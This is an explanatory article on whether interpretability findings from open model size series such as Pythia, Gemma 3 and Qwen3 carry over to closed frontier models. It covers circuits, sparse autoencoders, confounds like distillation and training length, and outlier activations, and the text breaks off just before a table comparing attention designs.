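# Model Size Series in Open Model Families as Evidence About Mechanisms in Frontier Models

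## What is a size series, and what is it used to show?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers often build one design in several sizes and release them under one name, as a model family. A size series is the members of a family arranged in order of size and compared on the same measurement. Size series matter most in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what goes on inside it, because they show how internal mechanisms change with model size.

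Researchers study size series largely for practical reasons. The most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly belong to companies that sell access to the outputs and keep the parameters private. Nearly every interpretability method needs those parameters, along with the activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this lack of access among the field's open problems, along with cost, because most academic groups cannot afford to run experiments on a very large model even when its developer publishes it. Outside researchers therefore work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and usually on the smaller ones. They then need to know whether a finding in a model of 2 billion parameters would still hold in a model a hundred times that size, which nobody outside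 the company can inspect.

### The vocabulary, on one sentence

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting this name indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, performs it.

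A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which process the tokens one after another. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. The heads and MLPs all read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of 768 numbers for each token.

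A circuit is a small part of this machinery that can reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 of the model's 144 heads and works mainly in three steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has appeared before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn attention away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The researchers measured success as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

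Claims of this kind rest on ablation, in which researchers remove or neutralise a component and see what the model can no longer do. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from that, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual level of output, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablation can also mislead because other components may compensate for the loss. When they knocked out the name-mover heads, other heads that are not normally involved in the task took over the copying.

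Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse test in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They left a candidate circuit unchanged and replaced the activations outside it with those from a sentence in which Mary, not John, gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the whole model's performance.

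Heads are parts that an engineer put there. A feature is something that training produced: a direction or unit in the activations that stands for an identifiable property of the text, such as "this is French" or "this is a person's name". Features rarely line up one to one with single neurons, since a model represents more properties than it has neurons. Hence the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard form. From an activation vector x the encoder computes

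f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and the decoder rebuilds x as W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries. A transcoder has the same two equations but a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a step of computation where an autoencoder describes a state. With a transcoder on every layer, researchers can trace which feature raised which. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built circuits this way. The tracing treats the attention patterns as given, which would be a handicap on the John-and-Mary sentence, where much of the work lies in where the heads attend.

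A linear probe, which takes less compute than any of these methods, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For instance, they might train one to identify which name appeared twice in a sentence from the activations at its last word. If the probe succeeds, the information is readable at that point, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, but that wouldn't show that the model plans.

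Steering is the opposite of ablation. Researchers add to a feature, or amplify it, while the model generates text. In the running example, they would amplify a feature for "John" and see whether the answer flips. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement accompanying the technical paper, has a plainer demonstration. The model normally replies that it has no personal preferences, but with a set of "pirate" features switched on, it names plundering as its favourite activity.

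Interventions are worth the extra effort because correlations can mislead, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found on this same task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 variants of the sentence and looked for autoencoder features that were more active when the model failed. The top feature had the automatic label "cryptographic keys", and it fired almost only when John gave "the keys" instead of a drink. The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences. If the feature were causing these failures by bringing in the wrong sense of "keys", zeroing it should have helped, but accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. In four of five reruns with fresh random sentences, a different feature ranked first. This is a small study of one small model, but the same problem applies to size series, where a misleading correlation that recurs at every size would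 produce a misleading trend.

### Four families

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents a model family built for this sort of research, after a survey of existing families found none that combined public data, a known training order and a consistent design across sizes. Pythia has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and from 6 to 36 layers, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models are named by total parameters, but Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and activations. The largest model is about 170 times the size of the smallest by total parameters, and about 600 times when embeddings are excluded.

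Google's Gemma 3 has versions with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind published autoencoders and transcoders for all five because, it said, some behaviours appear only at scale. Making them required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the transcoders they used stop at 14 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 goes much higher but has only three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

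### What a series can show

Comparing mechanisms across a size series requires a definition of what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. The third head in layer 4 of one model has no natural counterpart in another, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways mechanisms can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they form, how they connect to other components, and which region of the model's weights or activations they occupy. He treats having the same function as the minimum requirement. The other four can vary while the function stays the same, so comparing the models in a series can give several different results.

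The mechanism may stay the same as models grow. Tigges and colleagues found that every Pythia model they analysed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters uses name-mover, S-inhibition and copy-suppression heads on the John-and-Mary task. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of names that have already appeared. The match across sizes is close but not perfect, since the 160-million model does not use duplicate-token heads.

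A mechanism may sharpen with model size, meaning that it operates more strongly or more cleanly. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs per size with different random seeds. In larger models, this behaviour began earlier in training, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

A mechanism may sit at a different depth or in a different component in a larger model. Since larger models usually have more layers, researchers compare relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues placed some of their tools at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each Gemma model, so that layer 9 of the smallest corresponds to layer 31 of the largest. Trott found previous-token heads in layer 3 in some runs of the 14-million-parameter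 model and in layer 4 in others, with size and data held fixed, so a shift of about one layer between two sizes could be due to chance.

A mechanism may appear only above some model size. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen3 models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article is "an" because "accountant" comes next. On sentences of this type, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always chose "a", while the 14-billion model got most of the "an" cases right. The 4- and 8-billion models often failed, yet they already had features for the planned word, and amplifying those features fivefold made "an" much more likely. The mechanism therefore appears at a smaller size when measured by internal features than when measured by behaviour alone.

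A mechanism that depends on a single component in a small model may no longer do so in a larger one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) located single neurons that respond to French text in an early release of the Pythia models. Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8 per cent in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Larger models can still process French, so either many neurons now contribute or others compensate when one is removed, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. The ablation result does not distinguish between these explanations.

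### From the series to a model nobody can open

Any of these outcomes is a fact about the models that researchers measured. To get from there to a frontier model takes an argument, which usually goes unstated:

1. Researchers take the same measurement at every size in the series.
2. The results follow a pattern: they rise, fall or stay level with size.
3. Size caused the pattern, and not something else that differs between the members.
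4. The pattern continues beyond the largest member.
5. The target model lies on the same line as the series.
6. So the target model has the mechanism, in roughly the form and strength that the line predicts.

Only the measurement and the pattern are observations, and both are limited. For the John-and-Mary circuit, Tigges and colleagues left out the 70-million-parameter model, which never learns the task, and the two largest, which would have taken too many resources to analyse. That leaves at most five of Pythia's eight sizes. The task also has to be easy enough for small models, so a series is most informative about easy tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more than one way, would show different trends.

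The claim that size causes a difference is strongest for Pythia, where Biderman and colleagues kept data and design as constant as they could. In most other families, training also differs between sizes. A pattern based on so few sizes may not continue at larger ones. Someone who had tested Qwen3 only at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters would have seen a flat line at zero for "an" and missed the change that appears by 14 billion. Pythia models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn the John-and-Mary task fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion models have learning curves more like that of the 160-million model.

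Placing the target on the same line requires two easily confused inferences, one from smaller to larger models within a family and one from that family to another developer's model. Trott's definition of a model instance as a particular architecture with particular starting parameters and particular training data helps to distinguish them. Within a well-controlled family, a larger model differs in the scale of its architecture and its random starting parameters, but the training data are the same. Another developer's model can differ in all three, and for a proprietary model outsiders often do not know by how much.

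Opinions differ on how serious that is. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the strict view that frontier models differ so much in data and architecture that each needs its own analysis. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because particular research and commercial interests determine what gets built. But he also mentions the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that larger models trained on more data come to represent the world more alike. If that is right, inferring from one developer's models to another's should become safer as models grow.

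Direct evidence is thin and mixed. Hanna and Ameisen report that circuits for multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to chain one fact to another, look similar in Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and in Anthropic's far larger Claude. That is encouraging, though "similar" is a loose standard. Their own results on rhyme were less encouraging. Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word in advance and writes the line to lead up to it. Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters kept track of the rhyme but showed little sign of shaping the line to fit it. Haiku may differ because it is larger or because Anthropic trained it differently. We can't tell which from this comparison because the models differ in both size and training, and outsiders have no smaller version of Haiku to examine.

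## What changes between sizes besides size?

Few developers build the models in a family to differ only in size. For each model, they also choose how long to train it, how many layers to give it and whether to train it on raw text or on a larger model's outputs. A choice that changes along with size is a confound, because it may produce a pattern that looks like an effect of size. Developers vary these choices because they want the best model they can get at each size, and keeping the choices fixed would usually produce worse models.

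### The families side by side

Two design terms in the table below need explaining. An attention head matches queries against keys to select which earlier tokens to copy values from. In multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Embeddings are tied if the same matrix converts tokens to activations and activations back to tokens.

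The figures for Pythia come from Biderman and colleagues, and those for Gemma and Qwen come from the developers' reports, *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) gives a useful summary for Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Ministral 3. Tokens per parameter is the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters.

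| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Attention | Tied embeddings | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.3T at every size | 4,300 falling to 25 | multi-head | no | none |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2T, 8T, 13T | 770, 870, 480 | grouped-query | yes | 2B and 9B in pre-training, 27B not |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2T, 4T, 12T, 14T | 2,000, 1,000, 1,000, 520 | grouped-query | yes | all sizes |
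| Qwen3 (dense) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 36T at every size | 60,000 falling to 1,100 | grouped-query | up to 4B | smaller models, in post-training |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15.6T | 2,000, 220, 39 | grouped-query | no | none in pre-training |
| Llama 3.2 (text) | 1B, 3B | not comparable | not comparable | grouped-query | yes | pruned and distilled from larger Llama 3.1 models |
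| Ministral 3 | 3B, 8B, 14B | not comparable | not comparable | grouped-query | 3B only | pruned and distilled from a 24B model |

The table leaves out the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, which Google released after the technical report.

Pythia comes closest to a controlled series. Biderman and colleagues kept the data, their order and the batch size the same for every model. The batch size is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and small models conventionally used smaller batches. They retrained the whole suite after a first release in which three sizes had used double batches and the two largest had followed a different schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment goes. The learning rate still falls about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Depth also does not rise steadily with size, since the 410-million-parameter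 model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has only 16.

The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so the 70-million-parameter model saw about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model saw 25. Google's Gemma team describes 500 billion tokens as ten times the compute-optimal amount for a 2-billion-parameter model, meaning the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. That puts the optimum at about 25 tokens per parameter. The largest Pythia model therefore stopped near the optimum, while the smallest trained on about 170 times the optimal amount. As a result, the larger models in the series are also much less trained for their size. No series can hold both the amount of text and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. Google kept the ratio steadier in Gemma 3, so the larger models saw more text.

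Like Pythia, Qwen3 uses the same number of training tokens at every size, but Alibaba set the learning rate and batch size separately for each model, and the architecture changes in steps. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers and 16 query heads, while the 4-billion model has 36 layers and 32 query heads. The models that always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's test have 28 layers, and the smallest one in which they found features for the planned word has 36, so depth may have mattered as well as size. The 8-billion model has as many layers and heads as the 4-billion model, but its embeddings are not tied. Every model has eight key-value sets, so two query heads share each set in the smallest model and eight share it in the largest. The next section discusses whether this sharing alters circuits. The older Qwen2.5 is less regular, since its 7-billion model has 28 layers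 and its 3-billion model has 36, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

A series labelled "Llama 1B to 405B" combines two releases. Llama 3.1 starts at 8 billion parameters. The 1- and 3-billion models belong to Llama 3.2, and Meta made them by pruning, which removes parts of a larger Llama model, and then distillation. Mistral made all of Ministral 3 this way, repeatedly pruning and distilling from its 24-billion Mistral Small 3.1, as Hu and colleagues describe. The number of training tokens per parameter means little for such models, because they start from weights that were already trained. Llama 2, the previous generation, also changes more than size, since its 7- and 13-billion models use multi-head attention and its 70-billion model uses grouped-query attention.

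Even size can be ambiguous. Qwen3 includes two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The larger has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba reports that its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as its dense models while using a fifth as many active parameters. Ranking them by active parameters therefore places them too low relative to dense models, while using total parameters may place them too high.

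### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. In distillation it learns to match a larger model's probabilities for all the tokens that could have come next. After "John gave a drink to", the text supplies only "Mary", but the larger model, known as the teacher, also supplies some probability for "her", "the" and so on. In *Gemma 2* the smaller model, the student, minimises

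−Σₓ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c),

where c is the text so far, x runs over the possible next tokens, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. For Gemma 3, Google simplified this by sampling 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities and treating the rest as impossible.

The effect is large. The Gemma team trained a 2-billion model on 500 billion tokens in both ways, and its average over three benchmarks was 60.3 without a teacher and 67.7 with a 7-billion one. They also measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, on three smaller models:

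| | 200M | 400M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Distilled from a 7B teacher | 21 | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400-million-parameter model predicts text as well as an ordinary model 2.5 times its size. So distillation improves prediction as added size would, and a size series is supposed to measure the effect of size.

In Gemma 2, Google distilled the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models but trained the 27-billion model from scratch, so the largest model differs from the others in training objective as well as size. Either difference could cause a change between 9 and 27 billion parameters. The Gemma team mentions distillation "from 27B to 9B" as its target, which implies that the 27-billion model was the teacher. Finding the same feature in both models is therefore weaker evidence that any model of that kind learns it than if the two had been trained independently,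 because the smaller model may have picked it up from the larger.

Gemma 3 avoids this break because Google distilled every size. But a uniformly distilled series may make mechanisms look less dependent on size than they are, since even its smallest models learned from one large enough to have them. This is a conjecture, because Google's comparisons of distilled and ordinary models cover only their performance, not their internal mechanisms. It deserves testing because Gemma 3 is the family for which Google published autoencoders and transcoders at every size, and much of what researchers learn about features across sizes will come from it. The 1-billion model also lacks the image encoder that the larger models have, handles a quarter as much text at once, and has 30 per cent of its parameters in embeddings, against about 5 per cent in the 27-billion model.

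The problem is easier to avoid with Qwen3. In post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Alibaba used distillation for the smaller models, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the flagship. Comparing the chat versions therefore means comparing two training methods as well as different sizes. Alibaba also released base versions from before post-training, which researchers can compare without this difference.

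### The Pythia model that does not fit

Even in Pythia, one size differs from the others in its internal representations. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) found this using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two layers are. Layers from different models can have different widths, so their activations can't always be compared number by number. CKA compares the relations between tokens instead. If two models process the same 1,024 tokens, the researcher takes a layer from each model and calculates how similar every token's activations are to every other token's. This gives two tables of the same shape, and CKA measures how closely they agree.

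In the simplest form, let X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per token and with each column's average subtracted (hence "centred"). Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two tables match up to an overall scale and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. It does not depend on how either model numbers its neurons. Brown and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 random batches of text, for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

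Early layers were similar across sizes, perhaps because every model first has to assemble word fragments into words. The middle layers of the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models also resembled those of the 6.9-billion model, but the middle layers of the 2.8-billion model were unlike those of the other three. The 2.8-billion model seemed to diverge almost immediately, since its opening block of similar layers was two layers long instead of three. The usual quality measures would not have revealed this difference, because prediction error and benchmark scores improve fairly steadily with size across the family.

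Brown and colleagues looked for a cause in the architecture. The 2.8-billion model divides a width of 2,560 among 32 heads, so each head has a width of 80, compared with 128 in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion models and 256 in the 1-billion model. They offered the small heads as "one hypothesis" but did not test it. The hypothesis is somewhat doubtful because the 1-billion model's head width is proportionally further from 128, yet that model fits in well with the others. Perhaps only heads that are too small cause trouble. Training another 2.8-billion model with 20 heads of width 128 would help settle the question, as would retraining the original design with a new random seed, in case the first run was unusual.

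The irregularity matters for circuit research because the unusual model, at 2.8 billion parameters, is also the largest in which Tigges and colleagues analyzed the John-and-Mary circuit. They still found the familiar kinds of attention head there, so a model can have unusual representations overall yet perform a particular task in the usual way. The irregularity is more likely to distort trends in the representations themselves.

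CKA results also raise the question of whether size is the right variable. Brown and colleagues point out that depth and width grow together in Pythia while prediction error falls, so a trend across the series could follow any of these. Hu and colleagues tried to separate size from ability. They put about 1,000 words into prompts that framed each word differently, for instance as a category or as something to perceive, and recorded how each framing moved the word's representation. They then used CKA to compare these movements in Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model with those in models from several other families and sizes. Similarity to the Qwen2.5 model correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but at only 0.31 with number of parameters, which was not statistically significant. On a second measure of similarity, the correlations were closer, at 0.81 with MMLU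 scores and 0.67 with number of parameters.

A smaller model can outscore a larger one because developers keep getting better at training small models. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral scores 70.7 per cent on MMLU, compared with 66.7 per cent for the 8-billion Llama 3 and 54.8 per cent for the 13-billion Llama 2. Hu and colleagues concede that better data may explain both the higher scores and the greater similarity between models. Whether or not it does, parameter count poorly predicted which models resembled each other.

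### The case of the outlier activations

A well-known finding about size shows how such confounds can mislead. It concerns activations that are far larger than the rest, which make it harder to compress models by quantization, or storing numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits can represent 256 levels. If those levels must cover an activation a thousand times larger than its neighbours, nearly all the neighbours round to the same few values.

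*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) reported that such outliers appear abruptly as models approach 6.7 billion parameters. They looked like a property that only large models have, and consistent with this, compression had begun to fail at around that size. On this reading, any larger model should also have outliers.

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) asked whether size caused the outliers. They varied training settings, including weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero), dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and the number format used in the calculations. They found that the outliers depended on these choices, and that with suitable settings they could compress models of up to 52 billion parameters with little loss. Dettmers and colleagues did see an abrupt change in the models they studied, but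 growth does not inevitably produce it.

In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 model versions from eight families and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each. Within most families, the maximum grows with size. In Qwen2.5, it rises from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion, with no visible threshold.

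The maximum differs far more between families than between sizes within a family. At 27 billion parameters, it is about 1,850 in Qwen3.5 and 696,320 in Gemma 3, a ratio of nearly 380. In Qwen2.5, it grew less than fourfold as the model became about 21 times larger. A line fitted to Qwen2.5 would have mispredicted the maximum in Qwen3.5, from the same developer, by more than a factor of ten. The Gemma 3 models in this comparison were instruction-tuned and the Qwen3.5 models were not, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap. When Chen and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of Qwen2.5 at three sizes, the maximum changed by a factor of 1.4 at most.

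The maximum also varies with architecture and amount of training when size is roughly constant. It is 1,512 in the mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters and 35,328 in the dense 32-billion version. The same comparison in Qwen3.5 gives a fourteenfold gap. Ling-mini has published checkpoints from several stages of training, and its maximum rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. That increase is modest, but it means that tokens per parameter can affect an internal measurement even when size is fixed.

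Gemma 2 is the main exception to the steady growth of the largest activations with model size within a family. At the representative layers that Chen and colleagues tabulate, the largest values are 2,992 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 1,656 for the 9-billion and 157,696 for the 27-billion. The two smaller models were distilled, while the 27-billion model was trained from scratch. Gemma 3 is evidence against distillation as the reason for the smaller models' low values, since Google distilled all its sizes and they have the largest activations in the comparison. The 27-billion Gemma 2 also has attention heads half the size of the others'. The cause can't be identified from three models that differ in this many ways, and Chen and colleagues do not claim one.

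Chen and colleagues also did not directly rerun the original study. They record a single highest value per model, whereas researchers studying outlier features mostly check whether particular dimensions are abnormal across many tokens. The threshold at 6.7 billion parameters could in principle still hold for some families under the older definition, but a jump in some models can no longer justify inferring a law for larger ones.

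### What a clean test would need

A clean test needs models that differ only in size. They should be trained on the same text in the same order, with the same objective and number format, and either with no teacher or with the same one. Embeddings should be tied in all of the models or in none. The size of each attention head and the number of heads that share keys and values should stay fixed. The models should have no post-training, or all have the same kind.

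A larger model can have more layers or wider ones, and the best learning rate usually depends on size. The amount of training text and the number of tokens per parameter cannot both stay constant as size changes, so the most convincing design would be two series, each holding one of them constant. A mechanism that changes with size in both series is probably not a by-product of training length.

The other half of the test holds size constant and varies the other factors one at a time. Ahmadian and colleagues did this for training settings, and the Gemma team did it for design by training pairs of 9-billion-parameter models. A deep model averaged 52.0 over four benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for a wide one, and grouped-query attention scored 50.8, compared with 50.3 for multi-head. These performance differences are small, but the team did not report whether the models' internal mechanisms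 differed. If changing the design at one size alters a mechanism as much as moving through the whole series does, the series is not grounds for attributing the change to size.

Pythia shows that this kind of experiment is feasible for data too. Biderman and colleagues took saved versions of four of their models and repeated the last 7 per cent of training on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the retrained models were less stereotyped than the originals at every size, and at 6.9 billion parameters the bias reversed. Because only the pronouns differed between each retrained model's training and the original's, they could attribute the change to the pronouns.

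The main obstacle to doing the same for size is the amount of computing required. Training one copy of the Pythia suite took 136,070 hours on A100 graphics processors, more than half of it for the 12-billion model. Two series with several random seeds at each size would take many times that. In the meantime, researchers can look for nearly matched pairs within existing families. Pythia's 410-million and 1.4-billion models have the same number of layers and heads and differ mainly in width, with a slight difference in learning rate. The base versions of Qwen3's two smallest models also have the same number of layers and heads, and both tie their embeddings. A trend across a family that is due to size should usually appear within these pairs as well.

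## Do circuits survive an increase in size?

The best-studied circuit survives, at least in its method. On the John-and-Mary sentence, Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters go through much the same steps, although the individual heads differ and larger models use more heads. Results from other tasks and families are harder to interpret. The apparent size of a circuit depends on how researchers count its parts. Also, as models grow, they come to rely on a different type of head to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

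### The John-and-Mary circuit, step by step

The task has a simple solution: give the name that is not repeated. In GPT-2 small, the three steps that Wang and colleagues found work as follows on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to":

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and add a signal to the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads get the same information by a longer route. A previous-token head has already marked the word after the first "John", here "and", as following "John". At the second "John", the induction heads look for a word with that mark and find "and".
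2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John".
3. Also at "to", the name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

On average, the name-movers place 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

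Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence. When a text contains A B and later A again, they raise the score of B. In this circuit, they detect the repetition instead, so finding induction heads in a model is not enough to tell what they contribute to a particular task.

The same type of head can hurt performance in one model and improve it in another. GPT-2 small has heads that attend to the right answer, "Mary", and lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large errors. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads, which behave similarly, help in Pythia. By the time these heads act, both names already have high scores, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated one, "John".

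### How researchers find and check a circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They took one head's output from the second run and inserted it into the first only along a chosen route, such as its direct route to the final scores. If Mary's lead over John shrank, the head was contributing along that route. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect, and most of these were the name-movers. Patching the routes into the name-movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and another round revealed the heads that feed into those.

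This takes a separate set of runs for every head, so larger models need more runs. Tigges and colleagues needed circuits for six sizes of Pythia at each of 154 points in training, so they used a faster method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection between two components. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would change if each edge carried information from the altered sentence, and it scores all edges in a fixed number of runs. The researchers then assembled the smallest circuit of top-scoring edges that passed their 80 per cent test, considering up to 5 per cent of all edges.

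A circuit that passes this test is sufficient for most of the behaviour, but it may leave out parts that the model also uses. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. Their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom test completeness because it is complicated and resource-intensive, and there is no definitive method. Comparisons across sizes therefore mostly use circuits that reproduce most of the behaviour but may be incomplete.

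### The same steps with different heads

Besides the John-and-Mary task, Tigges and colleagues used three others that earlier research had analysed:

- After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she".
- After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should choose a number above 32.
- After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

By the end of training, every model except the smallest performed about equally well on each task. This makes the comparison fair, since differences between circuits do not simply reflect differences in ability. It also means that the study covers only tasks on which extra size brings little benefit, where a larger model would gain least from a new method.

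To compare the John-and-Mary circuits, the researchers measured how much of each step the known types of head explain. For the last step, they divided the direct effect of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads by the direct effect of all heads. They did the same for the heads that feed the name-movers and for those that feed the S-inhibition heads. The share explained was above 70 per cent for the last step in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and generally above 50 per cent for the other steps. These shares stayed fairly level through training once the circuit had formed.

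These figures support the claim that the models share a method, but other methods may also contribute. At some steps, up to about half of the effect could come from heads that fit none of the known types. The criteria for assigning heads to types were also lenient. A name-mover needed a copying score of only 10 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues found 95 per cent in GPT-2 small. Removing the head also had to reduce the model's preference for the right name. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, so it presumably relies on induction heads to detect the repetition.

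Heads can change roles even within a single model as it trains. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series such as "12" after "11", also lost its function, and a head in layer 11 took on more of that role at the same point. Performance remained steady throughout. If a model can replace its heads during training without changing its method, a difference in heads between two sizes is weak evidence of a difference in method.

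Larger models also have larger circuits. The number of components in the circuit, averaged over training, correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but these correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six model sizes. Tigges and colleagues conclude that as models grow, more heads take on the same role, and individual heads do not necessarily become more specialised.

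Parameter count may not be the right explanation, because Pythia's head count does not rise steadily with it. The 1-billion model has 128 heads, fewer than the 144 in the 160-million model and a third of the 384 in the 410-million model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Pythia, reports the sizes of other circuits. On a task of copying repeated sequences, the circuits had on average about 400 edges in the 70-million model, 1,400 in the 160-million, 3,500 in the 410-million, 900 in the 1-billion and 2,300 in the 1.4-billion. The 1-billion model's circuit was smaller than those of the 160-million and 410-million models, as its head count would suggest. On a subject-verb agreement task, however, the circuits grew with each increase in model size, from 30 edges to 386. Whether circuits grow with parameters or with the number of available components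 seems to depend on the task.

Tigges and colleagues also studied only one family, whose models share a design and training setup, so they cannot tell whether their results would hold in a family designed or trained differently.

### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on three tasks and concluded that attention design predicts the shape of a circuit better than size does. Pythia uses multi-head attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. The tasks were the John-and-Mary task, induction (continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens), and factual recall (such as completing "The capital of France is").

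Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to cut the model's performance by 80 per cent. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. The table gives these counts, with factual recall measured on facts that all three models in a family can recall.

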